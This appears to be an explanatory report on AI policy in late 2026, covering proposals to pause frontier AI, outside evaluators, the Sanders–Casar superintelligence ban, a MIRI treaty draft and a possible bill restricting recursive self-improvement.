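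A dath ilani politician who doubted the highest Keeper could at least assume that she had no financial stake in the outcome. On Earth, the people who know most about frontier AI mostly work for the companies that sell it. Their warnings may be sincere, but a government that relied on them to decide how long to wait could not tell caution from self-interest. This is a good reason to give outside evaluators real access and power, as Amodei proposes, and not to let the companies choose them.

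Semafor reports that supporters of rapid development reject Plan A's premise that an uncontrolled superintelligence would destroy humanity. Those who want a complete halt think the plan allows too much dangerous research to continue. The project replies that a stricter treaty would collapse sooner, so its dispute with advocates of a halt is largely about how much restraint governments will tolerate.

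### Washington in December 2026

Democrats won both houses of Congress in November and take control in January 2027. According to Transformer's *What the blue tsunami means for AI policy* (2026), this has made strong AI legislation much more likely. Any bill would still need President Trump's signature or enough votes to override a veto, and Trump's camp has so far been hostile to Amodei's plan. Parekh recounts that the heads of OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Microsoft, along with Elon Musk, supported the September call within hours, but that Nvidia's Jensen Huang dissented and Washington then called it a hoax.

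The Sanders–Casar bill has not become law. When Sanders announced it, Axios' *Bernie Sanders floats ban on superintelligent AI* (2026) said it was unclear how much support the bill would attract, but noted that he had found common ground on data centers with Steve Bannon, a former Trump adviser. In early December Sanders called AI a "national emergency" and again demanded a ban. Britain has not yet negotiated its compact, and the MIRI draft still lacks the American and Chinese support it would need to begin.

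A narrower measure may have better prospects. Casar told an interviewer in November that a "skinny bill" against recursive self-improvement should be a priority for the new Congress and might win some Republican votes. *Reason* points out that the existing bill uses the term only once and never defines it. Casar and Amodei are now both asking Congress to restrain recursive self-improvement. Casar wants to forbid it until people have better control over AI, while Amodei would let each new model be used for it once the model's waiting period ended.
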